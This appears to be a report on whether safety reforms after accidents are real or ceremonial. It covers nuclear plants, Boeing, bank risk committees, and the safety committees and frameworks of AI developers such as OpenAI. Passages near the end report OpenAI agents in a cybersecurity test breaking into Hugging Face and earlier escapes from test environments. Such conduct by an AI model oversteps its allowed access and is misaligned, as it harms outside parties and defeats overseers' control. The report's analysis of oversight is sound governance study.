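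Two things made INPO's inspections less likely to be ceremonial, even though it was an industry body inspecting its own members. Its inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look, and the companies they inspected had a financial interest in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, reactor owners share the cost of claims from a major accident. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that this made the plants each other's insurers. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant that refused its inspections could hardly get insurance.

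Devanney credits self-regulation, but throughout this period the NRC could order a reactor to shut down. After Deepwater Horizon, William Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, said that a body like INPO for oil drilling would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The commission later recommended such a body. The NRC and INPO still work closely together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

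INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential, so outsiders could not follow its inspections. But they could count unplanned shutdowns, in which a reactor's protection system stops it automatically after a fault or an operator's mistake. According to industry statistics, the average fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to below one by 2000. Unlike BP's injury rate, this figure tracks disturbances in the hazardous process itself, which happen often enough to reveal a trend long before another meltdown.

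It is unclear how much of the fall INPO caused. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), an industry document, credits later improvement to the plants' own safety culture, the NRC, INPO and rules that focus on the largest risks. Plants also had a financial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Every US plant belongs to INPO, so there are no US non-members to compare them with.

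Some members also did badly. At the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, electrical faults during storms led to unplanned shutdowns in 2013 and 2015, with operator error and failing equipment contributing. From the fall of 2015, federal regulators ranked Pilgrim one step above an ordered shutdown, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Years of issues at Pilgrim nuclear plant*. The regulator made that ranking public.

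### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In response, Boeing created a permanent safety committee of the board in 2019, split the roles of chair and chief executive, put all engineers under the chief engineer and opened a confidential reporting portal. Over the next three years it added rules for recovering bonuses from executives, a chief aerospace safety officer and an ombudsperson.

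In January 2021 Boeing also settled a federal criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) while seeking approval for the MAX. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and to improve its program for preventing fraud. In May 2024 prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by not doing enough to improve that program. The payment was a large sunk cost, but it did not change how the factories worked.

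After the crashes, Boeing announced that it would expand its safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. Boeing had told the FAA in 2009 that it expected the benefits of a formal system to be small. It then promised one in a 2015 settlement and began work in 2016, before the crashes, as Manufacturing Dive reported. Anyone who knew this history would have given Boeing less credit for the announcement.

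The FAA accepted Boeing's safety management system for commercial airplanes in 2020. In 2023, an expert panel ordered by Congress began examining how it worked in practice. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (FAA, 2024), found that the written procedures matched international standards but that many employees did not understand their role in them.

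Boeing counted how many people had completed the safety training but did not measure what they had learned. Product safety determined only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus for 2022. Some Boeing employees have long inspected and approved aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and in that role they must act independently of the company. The FAA panel judged that a reorganization had made it harder for managers to interfere with these employees. Managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide whom to furlough.

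The panel was finishing its work when a second failure became public. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after takeoff. Four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Everyone survived, with eight minor injuries.

Accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that factory workers opened the plug in September 2023 so that a contractor could repair rivets beside it. Boeing required a written removal record for such work, which would have triggered an inspection afterward. The day before workers opened the plug, an entry in the shared log noted that a record was needed, but nobody wrote one. Someone closed the plug on the evening of September 19, when no member of the specialist door team was on duty. The next day, when interior panels already covered the plug, a quality inspector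 signed off the rivet repair by checking the paperwork rather than the airplane.

According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), Boeing staff had been failing to follow the removal procedure for at least ten years. The FAA had accepted Boeing's corrections, but they did not work. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) adds that Boeing's safety management system was inadequate and had no formal FAA oversight in the two years before the accident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the FAA had been auditing Boeing more than 50 times a year without clear standards for the audits, and that it threw away inspection records after five years.

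After the door-plug failure, the FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, which directly limited the company's revenue. It also sought $3.1 million in fines (AM 590 The Answer, *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, 2025), which is less than the price of one airliner. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and promised to track each one.

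The FAA also tested whether it could again trust Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to fly. It had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. Quality findings were comparable over eight months, so the FAA gave the task back to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

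Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing inspectors is a clever design because both groups see aircraft from the same factories at roughly the same time. But it tests only the last check, and Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors. The FAA was also issuing the certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2023, and the airliner with the missing bolts still entered service.

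Different hazards could explain why the reforms after the crashes did not prevent the door-plug failure. Faulty design brought down the two airliners, while the door plug came loose because of faulty factory work. Experienced staff had also left during the pandemic. Slower production, rather than reform, could explain the improvement since 2024. Output fell well below the cap that year, partly because a strike closed factories for almost eight weeks, and slower work leaves more time to do it properly. Faster production will be a harder test. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line and speed up output.

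### Early signs that separated the cases

In all four cases, new safety bodies and promises appeared quickly. The cases differed in who could stop work, what inspectors could do about bad results, and which numbers managers watched.

| Case | Power to stop work | Power of inspectors to impose costs | What managers or regulators measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1986–2003 | The safety office signed launch approvals but relied on the shuttle program for money and analysis | Outside reviewers could only advise | Hazards on paper, while foam strikes became routine |
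| BP, 2005–2010 | The Baker Panel asked directors to monitor safety, which is weaker than a power to stop work | OSHA could fine; the Chemical Safety Board could only recommend | Mainly personal injuries before 2007 |
| US nuclear plants after 1979 | The NRC could order a shutdown | INPO's findings could affect insurance | Unplanned shutdowns |
| Boeing, 2019–2023 | Employees acting for the FAA could refuse approval, but managers influenced their pay | The FAA could, but accepted corrections that failed | Completed training courses |
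| Boeing since 2024 | The FAA controls increases in production | The FAA capped output | Quality findings on finished aircraft |

The power to stop work is useful only if the people who hold it can realistically use it. NASA's safety office signed the certificate that cleared each shuttle for launch, but its staff had to either endorse the program's analysis or argue against colleagues who had more data. A 2002 task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" to each launch, so that no shuttle could launch without its consent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this proposal imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt preparations.

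The US Navy's SUBSAFE program is an example of a safety reform that worked. The Navy started it two months after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, and limited how deep each submarine could dive until independent staff had recertified it. The program is also relatively immune to budget pressure. At an AI developer, an outsider could ask who pays for the safety team's computing time, and whether the team can block a launch without the product managers' agreement.

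The FAA could have restricted Boeing's production before 2024, but it kept accepting corrections to a procedure that staff continued to break. Outsiders therefore need to look beyond a regulator's formal powers and see whether it has used them, and whether it checks that the same fault has not returned.

Outsiders are easiest to mislead with measurements, because an accurate number can measure the wrong thing. BP's injury rate did fall, and Boeing's employees did complete their courses. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns might be the number of times a model got past a restriction during internal use. If the company published only how many employees had taken safety training, outsiders would learn little about that risk, just as Boeing's executives learned little from counting completed courses.

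### Why four famous cases cannot give a base rate

Three of these four organizations suffered another serious failure. NASA, BP and Boeing became standard examples of failed reform because a second disaster followed, while INPO became known because its industry improved. Companies that reformed after an accident and then had 20 uneventful years attract few investigators. Three in four is therefore a poor estimate of how often reforms fail, and a poor starting point for judging an AI developer.

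Studying only the companies that had a second disaster can be very misleading. Suppose 100 companies announce reforms after a disaster. Eighty give their safety office no power to stop work, and 8 of those have a second disaster. The other 20 do give it that power, and 1 of them has a second disaster. Someone who studies only the nine repeat disasters will find a powerless safety office in eight of them, or 89 percent, and may conclude that having one makes a second disaster very likely.

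But 72 of the 91 companies that had no second disaster, or 79 percent, also had powerless offices. A powerless office therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 for a second disaster, which makes it a poor predictor of which companies will have one. Most companies in the example avoid a second disaster whether or not their office has power. A powerless office is still worth fixing, because it doubles the risk in this example from 5 to 10 percent.

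Studying only successful organizations causes the same problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with the Navy's submarine safety program (SUBSAFE), the Navy's nuclear reactor program, and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force launches, because all three had largely avoided accidents. It reported that 2.9 percent of launches with such checks failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. Some of that gap may exist because the Air Force used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch. The Board did not look for organizations that had equally independent safety staff but poor safety records.

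The case studies are better at showing how reforms can fail than how often they do. To measure that, researchers would have to list every company that promised reforms after an accident, record what each one changed before the outcomes were known, and follow them all for years. Statistical studies of industry self-regulation come closer to this because they follow a program's ordinary members as well as those that made the news.

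## Board safety committees, new directors and chief risk officers

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive and overrule managers, but most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they supervise. After an incident, companies often form a board committee that deals only with safety, add directors with relevant expertise, or hire a chief risk officer, an executive who tracks dangers across the company. Each reform should bring bad news to people who can delay the next launch and do not depend on it.

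Suppose an AI developer plans to launch a model in three weeks, and its testers find that the model sometimes helps users write working malware. The product manager, whose bonus depends on the launch, has a reason to call the problem minor. If the company has an effective safety committee, the testers' report also reaches directors who gain little from launching on time. They know enough to ask how often the model does this and whether a proposed filter prevents it, and they can delay the launch until they have answers.

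### Where oversight breaks down

A committee cannot act on a problem that nobody reports to it. JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, when its London traders lost more than $6 billion. According to Bank Director, chief executive Jamie Dimon told a Senate committee that the London office had misinformed senior managers, who then misinformed the risk committee. He thought it "a little unrealistic" to expect the committee to catch the problem. The magazine also doubted that the three committee members' careers had prepared them to oversee such a complex bank.

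Executives can also bypass a review body. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said chief executive Sam Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. A board gives little protection when one executive can waive its review in conversation, even if its members are well informed.

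Some committees are well informed but can't veto decisions, like the safety office that NASA set up after Challenger. On other committees, the members have a veto but owe their seats to the chief executive, which was one sign of a powerful chief executive in the research on share buybacks.

An informed, expert and powerful committee may still accept too much risk. In *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, Wishnick describes two banks that collapsed in 2023 although federal rules required them to have risk committees. At Silicon Valley Bank, the committee tolerated breaches of internal limits and approved transactions that left the bank more exposed to rising interest rates. Credit Suisse's American risk committee allowed lending to one rich person's investment office that cost the bank $5.5 billion.

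Wishnick attributes the problem to directors serving shareholders. Shareholders keep the profits when a bank's gamble succeeds, but the public bears much of the loss when a large bank fails, so shareholders rationally want more risk than is good for everyone else. Directors who serve them faithfully will approve risks that the public would refuse. Wishnick suggests that the Federal Reserve could rewrite the committees' charters, change how members are paid and take action against individual members who fail at their task. AI developers have a similar conflict. A director with a large stake in the company gains from a successful launch but would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe.

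### Banks that had to add a committee

These failures show what can go wrong, but not whether committees usually help. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, gave researchers a rare chance to test that. Under the act and the rules that followed it, publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a board risk committee by 2015, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. The committee had to be separate from other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least quarterly. Its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to have worked in it.

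Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, with 980 yearly observations in total. Their main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, and they also looked at the average loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the crisis ended and many other rules changed in the same years. The study therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another, so that anything affecting both equally cancels out. Of the 52 banks above the $10 billion threshold both when the law passed and when the rule took effect, 38 already had a risk committee and 14 had to add one. If, for example, risk fell by five points at the first group and seven at the second,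 the estimated effect of the new committees would be a two-point reduction.

Risk fell sharply after the law passed, both at the 14 banks that formed new committees and at the banks that already had them. It fell slightly more at the banks that already had committees, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Each of the 14 banks could have pointed to a new committee and a less volatile share price, even though the committee had nothing to do with the improvement. An AI developer that reports fewer incidents after forming a committee may be in the same position, particularly if its competitors also had fewer.

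Balasubramanyan and colleagues also used regression discontinuity, which tests for a sudden change in risk at the legal cutoff. A bank with $10.5 billion in assets closely resembles one with $9.5 billion, except that only the larger one must have a committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop abruptly at $10 billion. The researchers compared banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets and found no significant drop.

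The evidence on chief risk officers is thinner because only four banks had to appoint one. Their share-price volatility rose relative to that of the 19 banks that already had a chief risk officer, by 23 percent of the typical level. This difference was no longer statistically significant without the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. Too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for a regression discontinuity test. Four banks are too few to show that risk officers do harm or that they have no effect.

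Fourteen banks is also a small sample, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from committees. Another measure, each bank's estimated chance of default, did show an effect in some versions of the test, though not around the cutoff. The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reports the same overall result as the 2019 paper. We can fairly conclude that forcing a bank to have a committee does not reliably make it safer, but this doesn't show whether a committee helps a bank that wants one.

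Banks also mentioned risk much more often during the same period. The average bank proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before its annual meeting, contained the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. Drexel University's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) notes that the mandate did not cause this increase. Someone judging the banks by their language would have thought their priorities had changed a great deal, whether or not they had.

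Balasubramanyan and colleagues could check from public filings whether a committee was separate, had an independent chair and met every quarter. But they could not judge objectively, from the biographies companies supplied, whether the members understood risk. The requirements outsiders could verify were the ones a bank could most easily meet without changing anything. Anyone judging an AI developer will face a similar problem.

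### How a risk officer can make others less careful

Chief risk officers became popular at American banks in the early 2000s, when new laws followed a series of corporate scandals and chief executives wanted to show that they took risk seriously. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the 157 largest banks from 1995 to 2010 to see what then happened to their holdings of derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a loan.

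Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to hold the riskiest kinds of derivatives, such as swaps and credit derivatives, according to the University of Toronto. They were no more likely to hold futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin offered two explanations. The first is that many of the officers arrived in their new jobs favoring complex derivatives, because risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and won it back by promising to raise profits for a given amount of risk. The second is that once a bank had appointed someone to watch over risk, managers on the trading desks assumed that risk was under control and policed their own behavior less. The researchers called this "organizational licensing", by analogy with "moral licensing", psychologists' term for people's tendency to feel freer to behave badly after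 doing something good.

Organizational licensing would make a ceremonial reform worse than no reform. If engineers at an AI developer used to check for dangerous behavior themselves and now expect a new safety committee to do it, total checking may fall, because a committee that meets four times a year cannot replace hundreds of people who look at the model every day.

The bank data do not prove that licensing occurred. Banks that planned to trade more derivatives also had more reason to hire a risk officer, which could produce the same pattern, and data on derivatives holdings cannot show what traders were thinking. Pernell herself noted that many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble. She wondered whether Canadian risk officers had a different agenda or whether chief executives and investors kept them under better control.

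### Having a committee and giving it power

More encouragingly, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) that banks with stronger and more independent risk management had a lower risk of very large losses. Their index of risk management combined six measures, including how much the chief risk officer earned compared with the chief executive and how often the directors responsible for risk met.

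This seems to conflict with the Dodd-Frank studies because the researchers measured different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that Ellul and Yerramilli defined their terms so broadly that every bank in the sample had a risk committee in every year and a chief risk officer by 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli's index therefore mostly captured how strong these arrangements were. The Dodd-Frank studies tested whether having them at all made a difference, in a group of banks that had none until the law required them. Both results can be true if having a committee makes little difference and giving it power makes more.

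*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better stock returns in 2007 and 2008, but that having a risk committee made no difference to returns.

The evidence is mixed on whether risk committees that banks set up by choice are more serious than those they set up under orders. Hines and Peters (2015), in *Voluntary risk management committee formation*, studied financial institutions that formed committees voluntarily between 1994 and 2008. They found no consistent improvement in risk or profits, and concluded that the committees' role was more symbolic than practical. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that large banks with committees in 2006 did no better in the financial crisis than those without.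 But from 2003 to 2018, banks that adopted a committee before Dodd-Frank had smaller losses on their worst days afterward, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Where such committees had more members with experience in risk or finance, the banks also had fewer bad loans.

None of this shows that a powerful risk officer makes a bank careful, because banks that are already careful may be the ones that pay their risk officers well and listen to them. That would be a serious problem for a legislator, since a law requiring higher pay for risk officers might achieve nothing. It matters less to someone who only wants to know which companies are careful. If careful companies are the ones that give their risk officers real power, that power is useful evidence of care even if it didn't cause it.

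In 2017, Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the risk committee chairs of 19 financial firms, 14 of them banks. All 18 who answered a question about their main contact named the chief risk officer, so they had a source of information besides the chief executive. The chairs said they spent about half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections, which left less time to look into dangers that no regulator had asked about. They rated how often the committee disagreed with management over risk policy at an average of 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5.

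The researchers took the interviews as evidence that these committees do more than rubber-stamp management's proposals. But the chairs were describing their own work, and those who agreed to talk may have been the more diligent ones. Rare disagreement is also hard to interpret. It could mean that managers expect hard questions and bring only sound proposals, or that the committee seldom asks hard questions.

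### New directors after accounting fraud

Fraud gives a company an even stronger reason to replace its directors. In *Restoring Trust after Fraud* (2005), David Farber compared 87 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, had identified as manipulating their accounts with similar companies it had not identified. Before the fraud came to light, the 87 companies had fewer outside directors and fewer financial experts on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. Their audit committees met less often, and their chief executives more often chaired the board.

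Three years later, the companies had caught up with the comparison group in their share of outside directors, and their audit committees met more often. Yet stock analysts and large investors had not returned in greater numbers, and Farber concluded that the companies still had a credibility problem. But those that had improved their boards had better stock returns, even after he allowed for differences in profits.

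Investors who held back were more cautious than those who welcomed buyback plans that companies never completed. A company can replace half its board in a year, but outsiders need longer to learn whether the new directors do anything differently. Farber measured board makeup and investors' reactions, so his results cannot show whether the new boards prevented further fraud. He also could not measure later boards at companies that went bankrupt soon after the scandal.

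### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff and investors objected. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but employees and investors would not accept the decision.

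In May 2024 OpenAI's new board created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. Its members included Altman and several of the company's technical leaders, whose decisions it was supposed to examine. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended its own reorganization, and from September 2024 it consisted of four outside directors. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the chair, and the other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer. The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief the committee on evaluations of major models, and that it had the power, "along with the full board", to delay a release. It was unclear from this wording whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

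The formal position of OpenAI's safety committee became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change only after OpenAI made several promises. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safeguards, including a halt to a release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

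This last promise addresses the conflict that Wishnick found in banks, where nobody had told the committees to put the public first. OpenAI also made the promise to law enforcement officials, so breaking it would be riskier than abandoning a policy on a website. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that the committee's concerns went beyond existential dangers to the whole range of safety and security problems in widely used AI systems. The article's example was a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health.

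In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that regarded the restructuring as a loss for the public, called the testimony encouraging and judged that the promise of a power to halt releases had been kept.

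Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee is more than ceremonial, since a committee that existed only for show would seldom ask for a formal delay. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew which models the committee held back and for how long, because OpenAI could lose its lead by delaying a flagship model for two months but would lose little by delaying a minor update for two days. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

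The committee's power to halt releases did not prevent OpenAI's most serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company was still testing the models, so no release was awaiting the committee's approval. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". By September 2026, outsiders still did not know whether anyone had told the committee about this or about earlier escapes from test environments. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

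The committee may have had the right to intervene earlier. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, it has a right of approval over company actions "relating to safety and security", which could include how OpenAI tests a model. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets those words. At any AI developer, a committee that reviews a model only when it is about to be released is too late to address dangers that arise during training and testing.

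In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021 and later founded an alignment research center. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted an obedient committee would probably have chosen someone else. JPMorgan's committee was weak partly because it lacked expertise, which Christiano has, although he will still depend on the company for information.

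### Anthropic's trust and companies with a controlling founder

In 2023 Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns a special class of shares that lets outside trustees elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government. In 2025 the trust appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board.

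The right to choose most of a board is a greater power than the right to delay a model, because the board can replace the chief executive, but it works more slowly. If Anthropic planned to launch a dangerous model within days, the trustees would have to rely on the directors they had already appointed. Those directors also have duties to a company that competes for customers and investment. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

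Outsiders can see whom the trust appoints, but they can't tell from an appointment how the new director votes. To judge the trust's influence when Anthropic loosened its safety commitments in February 2026, they needed to know whether any trust-appointed director had opposed the change and what the trustees had advised. A record of that advice would have been better evidence than the names of the directors the trust had appointed.

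At Google and Meta, founders hold shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about half the votes in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has more than half at Meta. Musk has long had voting control of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. At these companies, a founder who disagrees with a safety committee can usually vote its members off the board. The committee can still advise, and a founder who takes its warnings seriously can act on them faster than a divided board could. But its power depends on the founder's consent, so outsiders should judge the founder's record along with the committee's charter.

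Google's 2025 safety framework assigns reviews of dangerous capabilities to internal councils, such as one on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. These councils are likely to have more technical knowledge than a typical board committee and can meet at short notice. But their members depend on the company's managers for their pay and careers, much as Boeing's inspectors did.

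### What to look for in a safety committee

A recorded delay or refusal is the strongest sign that a committee has power, and it is most convincing when the record gives the date, the model and the reason. OpenAI's two formal delays became public through testimony in a lawsuit. A developer could instead publish each year how many models its committee reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long. A year with no delays would not prove that the committee was weak, since its existence might have made managers more careful. But several years with no delays would be a bad sign if the company also had serious incidents during that time.

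Committee members also need to hear from employees without asking an executive's permission. Stulz and colleagues looked for this in interviews with banks, but only six to eight of the 14 transcripts were clear on it. In about two-thirds of those, the chair or members spoke directly with employees below the chief risk officer, without that officer or the chief executive taking part. Similarly, an AI developer's committee would be able to call the engineer who ran a test and ask what the summary left out.

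Following up on what employees say takes time, and OpenAI's committee consists of part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that it would supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, but the agreement setting out this support is not public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the committee has no analysts of its own, it has to judge the company's safety work mainly from the company's reports.

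Who appoints and removes the members also matters. Until Christiano joined, every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the company that the nonprofit oversees. Altman sits on both boards, so he is a member of the one to which the committee belongs. In July 2026, two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. OpenAI had agreed that within a year of the restructuring at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano, who is a non-voting observer on the company's board, appears to meet that condition. A second independent director is an improvement, but he and Kolter are still a small minority of the nonprofit's board.

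Published minutes or findings would let outsiders check the rest. OpenAI must issue a public report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the first report to disclose the text that defines the committee's powers, what staff and money the committee has, when it had delayed models or required safeguards, and how it learned of the incidents that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could disclose all of this without revealing how to attack its systems. If some findings are too sensitive to publish, the committee could publish the date and outcome of each decision and give the full record to the attorneys general, who could check that the two agree.

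## Written safety policies and whether companies keep them

Most large AI developers put their safety rules in a safety framework. These documents typically include conditions for halting development, oversight arrangements and a procedure for updating the framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

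Outsiders can read a safety framework much as a lawyer reads a contract. They need to know what triggers each obligation, what the company must then do, and who decides. They also need to know what exceptions apply, who can change the text, and whether anyone outside the company would notice a breach.

### A clause on halting development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

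A model triggers this clause if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also triggers the clause if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. No single test can settle whether a model can find and exploit such flaws in "many" systems. OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as warning signs, but it decides whether a model meets the threshold by a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. This leaves room for honest reviewers to disagree and for a company in a hurry to prefer the more convenient answer.

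The required halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified a standard, which is easier than meeting one. Another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI could not just write a standard and carry on. But what counts as sufficient is another matter of judgment. OpenAI also does not define "further development," which could cover all work on the model or exclude safety training and work on its successor.

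OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person they designate, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, but only the board can reverse it.

As an exception, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The public acknowledgment is the most useful condition for outsiders because they can see whether OpenAI has met it.

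As with other decisions, the Safety Advisory Group recommends amendments and the chief executive decides whether to adopt them. The process requires no notice period or outside consent. The chief executive, whom the halt clause would constrain, can therefore rewrite it unless the board steps in. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so readers knew from the start that the clause was provisional.

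Outsiders would probably not see a breach. OpenAI promises to publish test results for major deployments, but the halt applies during development, when there may be no deployment to report. Employees can request a summary of the results and report violations internally.

In August 2026 the clause came close to applying for the first time. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold, and had paused some internal development. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold and set out the safeguards such a model required.

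OpenAI deserves some credit for pausing before it had concluded that Astra was Critical, since the clause did not yet strictly apply. But it paused only some of its development, and once it had published safeguards for Critical models, it could argue that it was free to resume. The clause would have required a halt only after Astra had reached the threshold and before OpenAI had specified the safeguards, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept developing the model during that period.

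### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Most frameworks are vaguer than OpenAI's halt clause. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company, they gave a score, a supporting quotation and a suggestion for improvement on every criterion.

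Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
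| Risk treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation, including how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow most from other industries. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers not already listed.

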